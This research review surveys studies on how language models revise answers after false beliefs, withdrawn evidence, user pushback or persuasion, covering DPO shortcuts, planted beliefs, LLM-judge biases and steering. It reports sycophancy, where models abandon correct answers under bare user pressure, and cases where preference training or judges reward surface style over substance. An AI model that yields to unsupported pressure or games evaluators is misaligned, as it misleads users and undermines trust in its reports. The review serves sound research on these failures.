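DPO can pick up such shortcuts. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) used it to train Qwen3-8B on 8,000 multiple-choice questions with a cue that always marked the right answer. The paper used $\beta$ = 0.1, as Jamei did. When the cue later marked a wrong answer, the model ranked that answer highest about 62% of the time. The cue was in the prompt, whereas any shortcut in Jamei's data would be in the replies.

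The sampling method creates another possible shortcut, which Jamei does not discuss. Every rejected reply about a false belief is the altered copy's most likely one, and every preferred reply is a random sample. Random samples tend to contain less predictable wording, whatever they say about the contradiction. Because the test pairs were built the same way, a model could score better on them by learning only to favour less predictable wording.

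*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a similar mismatch made safety training less effective. It used DPO to train models on preferred replies from GPT-4o and rejected replies from the model being trained. The training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, but the models often still gave harmful answers when users tried to trick them. Models were safest when they had written both replies. Jamei's replies also both come from the same model, but they were sampled in different ways. Choosing both from the 12 random samples and matching their lengths would remove the two most obvious shortcuts for telling them apart.

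Testing on new beliefs does not rule out shortcuts either, since a stylistic cue can work on any subject. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of ranking replies. One uses the likelihoods that DPO trains, and the other adds a separate scoring layer to the model. Ranking by likelihood did worse than the scoring layer when researchers paraphrased or translated the replies, but as well or better when the subject changed. Rewording Jamei's test replies would therefore be a harder test than changing the false belief.

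### From favouring a reply to writing one

An average rise of 7.61 in the margin multiplies the ratio of the recovering reply's probability to the compliant reply's by about 2,000. Jamei does not report the margins before training, so the compliant reply could still be more likely, as in the DPO example with the pen puzzle.

A margin can rise while the preferred reply becomes less likely, as long as the rejected reply's likelihood falls further. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows a toy case in which both probabilities shrink towards zero. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters and found that larger margins did not reliably bring better text, and that very large margins sometimes came with worse text. Reporting the two likelihoods separately would show whether Jamei's model became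 more likely to write the recovering replies.

Jamei accepts that preferring a reply differs from producing it, but calls the difference one of degree. Razin and colleagues found a large gap when they trained a small model to prefer routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. On new networks, the model ranked a correct route above an incorrect one 99.3% of the time but never produced a correct route. This is an extreme case, because such routes are very hard to find. Recovering replies are easier to write, and the altered Llama already produced some by chance. Still, we can only learn how often the trained model writes them by sampling its replies and counting.

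### Recovering from a belief or resisting it

The second test does use text that the models wrote, but Jamei gives only the average gains, not the scores themselves. A rise from 2.0 to 3.4 would leave the typical reply confidently wrong, while a rise from 6.0 to 7.4 would mean a clear attempt at correction.

The choice of prompts may also have inflated the gains. If the prompts came from the 382 test pairs, Jamei had selected them because the original Llama's most likely reply to each scored 5 or less, so almost any change to the model could raise the average. Training another copy on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected labels shuffled would measure this effect.

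Jamei's main concern is that the trained models may have absorbed the new false beliefs less deeply, in which case they would score higher because they had less to recover from. Every model went through the same fine-tuning with the same stopping rule, but two models can state a belief equally often and still differ in how firmly they hold it.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) offer a way to measure how firmly a model holds a belief. They planted false beliefs, for example that cakes should be baked at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. They checked whether a model used the belief in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it kept the belief when challenged. They also compared the model's internal states for planted and genuine facts. Researchers could fine-tune Jamei's trained and original models until both hold a false belief equally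 firmly by these tests, before showing them the contradiction. McKenzie and colleagues took a similar precaution by resetting the steering strength for each fine-tuned model.

Jamei describes the planted beliefs as relatively shallow. Slocum and colleagues planted much deeper ones by training on 40,000 synthetic documents per belief. Qwen3-32B rarely abandoned such a belief, even when told to think critically and look for contradictions. Recovering from these deeper beliefs would be more impressive than recovering from the shallow ones.

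The altered copy may also still encode the correct answers. Jamei argues that the replies in which it recovers are valuable because it lacks the correct answer and has to work through the conflict. But after Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on wrong answers, it gave wrong answers in generated text while still assigning higher probabilities to the right ones in multiple-choice questions. If the same is true of Jamei's altered Llama, some of its recoveries may come from recall rather than reasoning. Testing it with a multiple-choice question about each planted belief would help to check this.

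Asking an ordinary model to pretend to hold the false belief takes fewer resources than planting it. Jamei expects this to work less well because the model knows it is pretending. Slocum and colleagues found that models often abandon prompted beliefs when challenged. But nobody has yet compared the two methods by training one clean copy of a model on pretended confusion and another on planted beliefs.

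### One judge for training and testing

GPT-4 chose the training pairs and also scored the replies in the second test. If it tends to rate a certain style too highly, the training could teach that style, which would then raise the test scores.

Such weaknesses are common in models used as judges, but their effects differ. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, inserted phrases such as "let me think" between a right and a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 15% on the most vulnerable datasets. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), by contrast, judges including GPT-4o tended to mark down answers that contained phrases such as "I'm not sure", while human judges did not. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reply length especially affected a judge that did not reason first. *Evaluating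 Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that reordering the rubric can also shift numerical scores.

People could rescore a sample of the replies without knowing which model wrote them. The sample should include some replies that use the language of self-correction to reject a true claim. A judge that scores those replies highly is rewarding the style of a correction. Jamei proposes a similar check on the trained model.

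### The clean model's own reasoning

The method is meant to improve an ordinary model, but Jamei scored trained models' written replies to contradictions only when those models had a newly planted false belief. Jamei leaves the more direct test, with no planted belief, to future work. Its outcome is hard to predict, partly because the clean model learned from an altered copy's mistakes rather than its own on-policy errors.

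Sadowski and Chudziak's tax cases would suit this test, since they come in consistent and contradictory versions. Researchers could give them to the original Llama, both trained versions and the copy with shuffled labels, and would need to count both the contradictions each model reports and the consistent cases it wrongly questions. Puzzles like the one about the pens, where the wording shows which premise is wrong, could test whether a model also finds the faulty assumption and leaves the rest of its answer alone.

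## Withdrawn evidence: when to keep a conclusion and when to change it

Suppose a user asks a model to choose one of three candidates. Whoever has priority wins, and if nobody has priority, the highest score wins. A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority, so the model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. B is still the right choice, because B has the highest score. If A had 9 points and B had 7, the right choice would change to A.

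Jamei's altered models had to give up a false belief. In the candidate puzzle, the model's first answer, B, was sound, and the model has to decide whether it still holds after one of the reasons for it is withdrawn. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) found that models often wrongly abandon B. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated this mistake on the candidate puzzle but helped much less on other kinds of problem.

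### What a withdrawal changes

Withdrawing a statement is different from denying it. If the user had added "B does not have priority" and left the original statement in place, the premises would contradict each other. A withdrawal only takes something away. Park and colleagues define the right answer by working it out again from what is left. If $E_0$ is the original set of facts and rules and $R$ is the part that the user withdraws, then

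$$E_1 = E_0 \setminus R, \qquad y_1 = f(\mathrm{Cl}(E_1), q)$$

Here $\mathrm{Cl}(E_1)$ is everything that follows from the remaining evidence, and $f$ picks out the answer to the question $q$. The old answer doesn't appear in the formula, so the model should neither favour it nor avoid it.

Computer scientists and philosophers worked on this problem long before language models. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance systems, from 1979, record the reasons for each belief, so that a program can identify which beliefs are affected when an assumption is withdrawn. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the AGM theory, which is named after them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the theory distinguishes contraction, which removes a belief, from revision, which adds a belief and removes whatever conflicts with it.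 In a contraction, a rational thinker gives up as few other beliefs as possible.

Which beliefs someone must give up depends on why they hold them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her not to. If they had merely lost their grounds for expecting the party's support, Bob would have no view about her vote.

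A language model doesn't keep an explicit record of this kind. The withdrawn statement and the model's first answer stay in the conversation, and the model has to disregard the statement without disregarding everything near it.

### Dropping the candidate along with the priority

Park and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families. Without written reasoning, the models answered nearly every initial question about the candidates correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change and 46.7% when it should stay the same.

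The 93.1% overstates the models' ability. A model that ruled out the candidate who had lost priority, then picked the better of the other two, would always be right when the answer should change and always wrong when it should stay the same. OLMo 3 7B comes very close to this, with 98.9% and 0.2% respectively. The 46.7% is an average over very different models. Qwen3 14B kept the right answer 17.1% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 91.1% and Qwen3 32B 97.8%. Qwen3 32B also made every necessary change, and it could hardly have done both without comparing the scores.

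Letting the models write a brief reason before answering raised the average for keeping the answer to 74.5% and barely changed the average for changing it, at 91.8%. Qwen3 14B rose from 17.1% to 97.5%, but Mistral 7B only from 5.4% to 9.0%. The written reasons also show how the mistake happens. In one case, U has 701 points, X has 774 and S has 837, and the user withdraws S's priority. Gemma 3 27B correctly wrote that the highest score now decides, then added "X has the highest score at 774". It had left S out of the comparison, as though the user had withdrawn S itself.

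The researchers also adapted three existing datasets. In bAbI, the model follows reports of people's movements. If Mary is reported to have moved to the kitchen and then to the garden, the model should conclude that she is in the garden. Withdrawing the first report doesn't change that conclusion, but withdrawing the second changes it to the kitchen. FOLIO and ProofWriter are sets of logic problems in which a statement is True, False or Unknown. Each pair of figures in the table gives the ten models' average accuracy, first without a written reason and then with one.

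| Task | First answer | Answer should stay | Answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100% | 46.7%, 74.5% | 93.1%, 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5%, 79.8% | 56.4%, 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9%, 53.5% | 81.3%, 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6%, 41.2% | 42.3%, 58.4% |

The candidate puzzle is the cleanest test of how models handle a conclusion that loses one reason and keeps another, because the figures from the other tests mix several problems. The models got many of the first answers wrong there, so some low scores reflect weak logic rather than poor revision. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, when the answer should change, the correct new answer is always "Unknown", which rewards a model that says "Unknown" after any withdrawal. In bAbI, when the answer should stay the same, the withdrawn report is either old or about someone else. It never supported the answer, so a model that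 changes its answer is overreacting to an irrelevant withdrawal.

One ProofWriter problem shows models making two separate mistakes. It states that the bald eagle is big, that the bald eagle is blue, and that if the bald eagle is big then it is blue. The user first withdrew the statement that the eagle is blue, along with two irrelevant rules. The eagle must still be blue, because it is big, but all five models whose reasons the paper prints got this wrong. Llama 3.1 8B found the rule but wrote that the eagle's being big "is not enough" to derive that it is blue. When the user also withdrew that rule, the remaining information didn't determine whether the eagle was blue, so the right answer was "Unknown". Three of the five models answered "False", treating the lack of support for the statement as proof that it was false. The researchers chose this problem because so many models failed it,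 so it doesn't show how common these mistakes are.

There is only weak evidence that models rely too much on their own first answers. For nine of the models, Park and colleagues stopped the last token of the prompt from drawing on the first answer. In the candidate puzzle, this raised accuracy by only 0.9 points when the answer should stay the same. Stopping that token from drawing on the original evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 points. These are rough indications, because the information could still reach the model through other tokens and the comparison used separately generated first answers.

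### Keeping a conclusion that has lost its support

Models also fail in the opposite direction. In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) edited problems from FOLIO and ProofWriter by removing support or by adding a supporting fact, a fact that defeats the conclusion, or something irrelevant. The models didn't write any reasoning. Dhanda compared the probabilities they gave to "True", "False" and "Uncertain" before and after the edit.

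Dhanda measures inertia on problems where the model's first answer was right but should then change. Inertia is the share of these problems on which the model repeats its first answer.

| Model | Right before the edit | Right after the edit | Inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 30.0% | 40.0% | 40% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 66.7% | 46.7% | 60% |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.0% | 45.0% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 95.0% | 85.0% | 20% |

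When an edit removed the support for a conclusion, the right answer was "Uncertain", but Qwen3 1.7B and 4B never gave it. The 1.7B model was right every time an edit added support, so it could respond to new supporting evidence but not to the loss of old evidence. Phi-4-mini, about the same size as Qwen3 4B, got two thirds of the removals right but also changed 10% of the right answers it should have kept. The smallest model said "Uncertain" after every edit, so it was right about removals without revising anything. Dhanda tested each model on only 20 or 30 problems, so the exact rates mean little, but a score of zero on removals is hard to explain by chance alone.

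Qwen3 4B appears in both studies and doesn't consistently favor keeping or changing its answers. In the candidate puzzle, it made every necessary change but kept only 29.2% of the answers it should have kept. On ProofWriter, it was right in 49.0% of the cases where the answer should stay and 15.4% of those where it should become "Unknown". Some of its wrong answers in the latter cases may have been "False" rather than the old conclusion, as with the eagle. Still, training that only made this model more likely to change its answers would probably help on ProofWriter and hurt in the candidate puzzle.

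An older dataset, Belief-R, adds premises instead of withdrawing them. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) based it on a psychology experiment from 1989. In one item, a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and she has one. The model should conclude that she will study late. The item then adds a third premise, that she will study late in the library if it stays open. Most people take this to mean that the library has to be open, so the expected answer becomes that she may or may not study late. If the third premise is instead that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, it only gives her another reason to go, and the original conclusion stands.

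Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models, up to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. Most of the smaller models that could handle the two-premise version almost never updated their conclusions. Models that updated more often tended to do worse when they should have kept their conclusions. The best average of accuracy on cases that required updating and cases that didn't was about 50%, which a model could match by never updating. Asking for a chain of thought made no significant difference.

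These scores need some caution because, in strict logic, the woman will study late regardless of the third premise. The question asks what "necessarily" follows, so a model that reasons strictly gets the item wrong. The expected answers come from human annotators, and at least four out of five had to agree. Belief-R therefore partly tests whether a model interprets a premise as people do, whereas in the candidate puzzle and Dhanda's edits, the rules determine the answer.

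### Instructions and steering

Telling a model how to treat withdrawn evidence helps a little. Park and colleagues tried 13 instructions on five of their models: Qwen3 4B and 14B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, and Llama 3.1 8B. In some, they told the model to exclude the withdrawn evidence, answer from what remained, and keep its previous answer if it still had support. When the models answered without written reasoning, these instructions raised accuracy in cases where the answer should stay the same by an average of 3.2 points over the four tasks, to 45.2%. General advice to answer carefully raised it by 1.4 points. In the candidate puzzle, the two kinds of instruction raised it by 8.6 and 7.0 points, so most of the benefit there may come from encouraging care.

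An instruction can also push a model towards the same answer whether or not the evidence supports it. One FOLIO problem has the premise that the last summer Olympics was in Tokyo, so the conclusion that it was not in Tokyo is "False". Gemma 3 4B, writing a brief reason, correctly kept the answer "False" when the user withdrew an irrelevant premise, but wrongly kept it when the user withdrew the premise about Tokyo. With the instruction to use the remaining evidence, it answered "Unknown" both times, which was correct only when the premise about Tokyo had been withdrawn.

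The researchers also made steering vectors from the models' internal states under these instructions and added them to one layer at a time. Some layers improved both kinds of case, while others improved one and worsened the other. The layer that helped most with keeping answers also helped most with changing them in Qwen3 14B, but not in Gemma 3 12B. This was an exploratory test on the training examples, so anyone using it to choose a layer would need to check the gain on new problems.

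### Training on withdrawals

Fine-tuning the same five models had a much larger effect. For each task, Park and colleagues used LoRA to train a separate copy of each model on 500 examples, or 1,000 for the candidate puzzle. The correct response was to keep the answer in half of the examples and to change it in the rest. Each example kept the model's own first answer in the conversation, whether it was right or wrong. They trained the models only on the final answer after the withdrawal, with no written reasoning.

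The next table shows accuracy averaged over the five models. Each cell gives accuracy for answers that should stay, then for answers that should change. The models could write a reason only in the condition shown in the third column.

| Task | Before training | Before training, with a written reason | Trained on this task | Trained on the candidate puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 54.9%, 90.5% | 94.1%, 84.8% | 99.4%, 99.7% | 99.4%, 99.7% |
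| bAbI | 68.1%, 55.0% | 81.8%, 81.0% | 99.6%, 99.7% | 74.0%, 60.1% |
| FOLIO | 20.6%, 93.5% | 56.1%, 81.8% | 56.7%, 95.8% | 26.6%, 89.9% |
| ProofWriter | 24.2%, 48.6% | 42.6%, 56.2% | 77.4%, 82.3% | 26.2%, 51.2% |

Training on a task made every model better at keeping right answers on that task, by between 6 and 83 points. Accuracy when the answer needed to change also rose on average, though it fell slightly for some models. The FOLIO result is less certain than its 1,000 test examples suggest, because the researchers built them from only 24 original problems by renaming things, reordering premises and negating conclusions.

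A model can get near-perfect results on the candidate puzzle without any skill at revision. In both the training examples and the test, the right answer after the withdrawal is always the candidate with the highest score. So a model can learn to pick the highest-scoring candidate whenever the question is repeated, and ignore what the user withdrew. Withdrawing a candidate's score instead, or repeating the question without withdrawing anything, would expose that shortcut.

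ProofWriter is harder to pass with a shortcut because each problem appears twice with the same facts and rules, and only the withdrawn items differ. A model that always said "Unknown" would be wrong whenever the answer should stay the same. The gains on ProofWriter are therefore better evidence that the models learned to use the withdrawal. But they must have learned other things too, because when the answer should stay the same, the trained models were right 77.4% of the time, while before training only about 61% of their first answers to these problems were right. Some of the improvement probably comes from better deduction in general, and training a copy on the same problems without withdrawals would show how much.

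### How far the skill carries over

If the candidate puzzle had taught a general habit of checking what remains, the trained models should have improved on the other tasks without more training. On average, the share of right answers they kept rose by 2.0 points on ProofWriter, 5.8 on bAbI and 6.0 on FOLIO. But the share of necessary changes they made on FOLIO fell by 3.6 points, which offset more than half of the gain there. This trade-off was clearest in Gemma 3 4B, which kept 23.4 points more of its FOLIO answers but made 12.4 points fewer of the necessary changes. Llama 3.1 8B got worse on both measures.

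Training on a more similar task doesn't guarantee a benefit either. ProofWriter and FOLIO use the same three labels, and in both, an answer that changes becomes "Unknown". But after Gemma 3 4B was trained on ProofWriter, its accuracy on FOLIO problems where the answer should change fell from 89.8% to 62.2%.

Having models write a brief reason, without any training, helped them keep right answers on all three of the other tasks more than training on the candidate puzzle did. On FOLIO it did about as well as training on FOLIO itself (56.1% against 56.7%), although it made models less reliable at changing answers that needed to change. This may be because writing a reason gives a model room to go through the remaining evidence, which works in much the same way on any subject. A model trained on bare answers has no such procedure to copy, and can do well by learning what the answers to one task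 look like.

Park and colleagues did not train the models on written reasons. Training on such reasons across several tasks, then testing on a task left out of training, would be a fairer test of whether models can learn a general skill of revision. The reasons would have to name the evidence that still supports the answer, or show that none does, because a model can give the right answer after a withdrawal without checking the remaining evidence.

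## User pressure and new evidence

In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, the user withdrew evidence. A user can also dispute the model's answer, with or without new evidence. Training a model to resist unsupported objections often makes it worse at accepting good evidence, and training it to accept evidence often makes it give in more to unsupported objections. Training on both kinds of objection together helps, but not for every model or subject.

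### Two reasons to change an answer

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives one example of a model changing its answer under user pressure and one of a model changing its answer after receiving new evidence. In the first, the user asks for Brendan Canty's occupation, and the model correctly answers musician. The user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" and the model changes its answer to poet. In the second, the user asks who composed Violin Concerto No. 1, and the model says Tchaikovsky. The user supplies a reference note about Max Bruch's Violin Concerto No. 1 in G minor, and the model changes its answer to Bruch.

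Ma and colleagues call the change to "poet" unsupported yielding and the change to "Bruch" rational updating. They measure each as a rate:

$$\text{yielding} = \frac{\text{right answers abandoned under pressure}}{\text{right first answers}}, \qquad \text{updating} = \frac{\text{wrong answers corrected after evidence}}{\text{wrong first answers}}$$

The researchers tested four open-weight models on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), PopQA (facts about lesser-known people, places and works), EX-FEVER (claims to mark true or false) and AQuA (mathematical word problems). To apply pressure, the user named a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" The researchers presented evidence for the right answer either as a reference note or as the user's opinion, beginning "I think". The table gives results before any training, averaged over the four datasets.

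| Model | Yields to pressure | Updates on a reference note | Updates on the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

On EX-FEVER, Llama 3.1 abandoned 91.2% of its right answers when the user named the opposite verdict, but corrected only 56.4% of its wrong ones when the user offered supporting facts as an opinion. Reading comprehension may explain part of the gap, because the user states the answer in the first case, while the model has to work it out from the facts in the second.

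Researchers usually explain this deference, called sycophancy, as a result of training models to win users' approval. But a model that simply favoured whatever the user said should have updated more when the note came from the user, not less. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested the explanation more directly on four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They told each model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. When the user and a seemingly reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. Shapira and colleagues therefore see sycophancy as giving too much weight to the user's word, which is weak evidence.

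### Training to resist pressure, accept evidence, or both

Ma and colleagues built three sets of DPO pairs for each model from its own behaviour. In the preferred replies, the model keeps a right answer when the user disagrees (the pressure set) or corrects a wrong answer after being given a note (the evidence set). The joint set combines the two. The pressure sets contained 233 to 1,006 pairs and the evidence sets 786 to 986. The researchers trained the models with LoRA and tested them on new questions.

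The clearest trade-off came from training Llama 3.1 on the pressure set. On EX-FEVER, its yielding fell by 32.9 percentage points, but its updating fell by 53.7 points on reference notes and 48.9 on notes presented as the user's opinion. Suppose that every right answer meets bare disagreement and every wrong one meets a reference note. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, the training pays off only when

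$$a \times 32.9 > (1-a) \times 53.7$$

So *a* must be above 62%. Before training, Llama answered 62.6% of a separate set of EX-FEVER questions correctly, which is about the break-even point. The training also lowered the accuracy of its first answers by 7.1 points.

The evidence set could have the opposite effect. On AQuA, it raised Llama 3.1's updating on reference notes by 15.0 points but also raised its yielding by 11.7. This trade-off is not inevitable, since on PopQA the pressure set cut the same model's yielding by 41.9 points while its updating rose by about 10.

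Ma and colleagues count a result for either set as a trade-off only if the training achieved its own aim. The pressure set reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and in 9 of those 12 at least one measure of updating got worse. The other four combinations all used Qwen3, whose yielding rose by 4.5 to 17.4 points, so they can't show how successful resistance would have affected updating. The evidence set achieved its aim in 13 combinations, and yielding rose in 7 of them.

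Joint training removed the trade-off on EX-FEVER for Llama 3.1. Yielding fell by 26.4 points, while updating rose by 0.9 points on reference notes and 9.7 on the user's opinions. The next table gives the number of datasets, out of four, on which joint training both reduced yielding and increased the two measures of updating. It includes a version that used SFT on the preferred replies alone.

| Model | Joint DPO | Joint SFT |
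|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

These counts treat small and large changes alike. Gemma missed a perfect score with DPO because one measure of updating fell by half a point on EX-FEVER, even though its yielding fell by 15.4 points there. Qwen3's one success with DPO involved changes of 0.3 to 1.5 points.

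Ma and colleagues class the seven remaining DPO results as trade-offs, but six also missed the aim of joint training, which was to reduce yielding and improve at least one measure of updating. Joint DPO raised Qwen3's yielding by 7.2 to 17.5 points on three datasets. SFT on the same preferred replies lowered it slightly on the three datasets where joint SFT succeeded, so the training method probably caused part of Qwen3's poor results. Qwen3 also had little room to improve on PopQA and AQuA, where it initially yielded only 6.1% and 3.9% of the time.

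SFT on a single aim had much the same side effects as DPO. Training on the pressure set reduced yielding to user pressure in 13 combinations, but updating on new evidence got worse in 9 of them. Training on the evidence set improved updating in 14 combinations, but yielding rose in 9 of them.

All four models are small. Each conversation has only two turns, so the study doesn't cover a user who repeats a false claim many times. The notes always support the right answer, so a model that accepted every note would score perfectly on updating, and training on such notes can't teach a model to recognise bad evidence.

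### Larger models and misleading arguments

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on attempts to persuade it toward both right and wrong answers. The persuader used the same techniques for both, such as logical arguments and appeals to experts, so the model couldn't tell from the form of a message whether to accept it. The table shows how often the model changed its answer after three rounds of persuasion, on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects and about safety.

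| Training | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Safety: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| Resisting only | 14.4% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Both | 89.4% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 14.0% |

Models trained only to resist pressure abandoned the fewest answers, but they almost never accepted corrections. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept corrections worked well on safety questions, but on knowledge questions they still abandoned nearly three quarters of their correct answers.

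In an earlier study, *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had better results with a larger model. They had two small models debate trivia questions, preferred the replies that led to more right answers later in the debate, and used these preferences to train Llama 3.1 70B. On new debates, its accuracy rose from 54.5% to 80.4% when the other side argued for a wrong answer, and from 61.5% to 68.7% when the other side offered the right one. Training the model only to resist persuasion lowered its accuracy in the second case to 13.7%.

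Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with about 96% accuracy whether an 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way would switch answers, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and the alternative. Comparing these probabilities works for trivia that the model partly knows. But it could also make a model reject a true claim to which it gives a low probability, which is when evidence matters most.

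### Why the two behaviours move together

Ma and colleagues looked for the parts of each model that produce yielding and updating. They scored individual neurons and attention heads (the parts that bring in information from other tokens) by estimating how much each one's response to the user's second message shifted the balance between the right and wrong answers. The 50 highest-scoring neurons for yielding and the 50 for updating overlapped by 38% to 90%, depending on the model and dataset, compared with less than 0.03% expected by chance.

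They also computed a steering direction for each behaviour by averaging the change in the residual stream when the second message arrives. The two directions had average cosine similarities of 0.40 to 0.84, so steering along one also tends to move the model along the other.

Both comparisons use a conversation without a second message as the baseline, so some of what yielding and updating have in common may come from receiving any follow-up about the answer. Adding a baseline with a neutral message, such as "Please check your answer", would show how much.

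Shapira and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they changed the models and observed the effect on both behaviours. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that seemed to support sycophancy, then set those weights to zero. They chose the weights using only examples of users pressing the model to abandon a correct answer. The models became less sycophantic, even on new questions and with new wording, and did about as well as before on general tests. But they also became less likely to accept correct answers from experts, reference works and tools.

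When the researchers repeated the selection using claims from reliable sources instead of user pressure, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the selection for sycophancy with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. Sycophancy and the response to reliable sources therefore share some weights but not all, so it may be possible to change one without the other.

### Steering with independent directions

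Lee's steering vector stopped Qwen3-4B from abandoning right answers but also prevented most of its corrections. To avoid this side effect, Ma and colleagues removed from each direction the part that it shares with the other. If $v_y$ is the yielding direction and $v_u$ the updating direction, the new yielding direction is

$$v_y^{\perp} = v_y - \frac{v_y \cdot v_u}{v_u \cdot v_u}\,v_u$$

For example, if $v_y$ = (1, 0) and $v_u$ = (0.6, 0.8), their cosine similarity is 0.6. The new direction is (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48), which is at right angles to $v_u$. Adding it to the state does not change the state's position along $v_u$ at that point in the model, although later layers may mix the two directions again.

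The researchers tested this on TruthfulQA in 36 settings, one for each combination of four models, three places to steer and three aims. They called a setting selective if yielding did not rise and both measures of updating improved. Making the directions independent raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10. Llama 3.2 improved most, rising from 0 to 3, but Llama 3.1 fell from 2 to 1. Gemma's best result came from one of the original directions.

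The test had only 120 questions, so these gains amount to a small number of answers. In its best setting, Llama 3.2 abandoned two fewer of its 45 right answers and corrected one more of its 75 wrong ones on each measure of updating. In its only selective setting, Qwen3 corrected one more wrong answer on each measure and yielded just as often. Gemma improved more, abandoning four fewer of its 39 right answers and correcting five to eight more of its 81 wrong ones in its best setting. With so many settings, some would look selective by chance. Ma and colleagues present the method as a preliminary exploration.

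### What a low rate of changed answers can hide

A model can score well on sycophancy tests just by rarely changing its answers. Shapira and colleagues tested models with suggestions that were right half the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Opus therefore missed many corrections it had good reason to accept.

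Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separate a model's ability to tell right users from wrong ones from its overall readiness to concede. If $H$ is how often it concedes when the user is right and $F$ how often it concedes when the user is wrong, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a higher $c$ means more reluctance to concede. Among the seven models tested, GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro discriminated best, with a $d'$ of 1.5 to 1.8. The Ministral models and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed below 0.9. Merely naming a textbook, without quoting it, made five of the seven models readier to concede and four of them worse at discriminating.

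Basta and colleagues then told three of the models to change an answer only if a recheck or a checkable fact supported the change. Llama 3.3 70B's concessions fell from 97% to 11% when a wrong user claimed authority, but they also fell from 99% to 38% when the user was right. Under some kinds of pressure, Llama became better at distinguishing correct users from incorrect ones, partly because it had conceded to nearly everyone before. GPT-6 Luna conceded less often but was no better at telling them apart.

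Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, found a similar pattern when other models, rather than a user, disagreed. They tested 23 open-weight models. Among prompts that didn't ask for reasoning first, every one that significantly helped models keep right answers also made them accept fewer corrections. Asking a model to work through the question first improved both in subjects where the models could usually derive the answer, raising the share of right answers kept by 7.2 percentage points and the share of corrections accepted by 9.6. On hard science questions and factual recall, keeping more right answers still meant accepting fewer corrections. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that general reasoning prompts did not reliably prevent harmful changes while preserving good ones.

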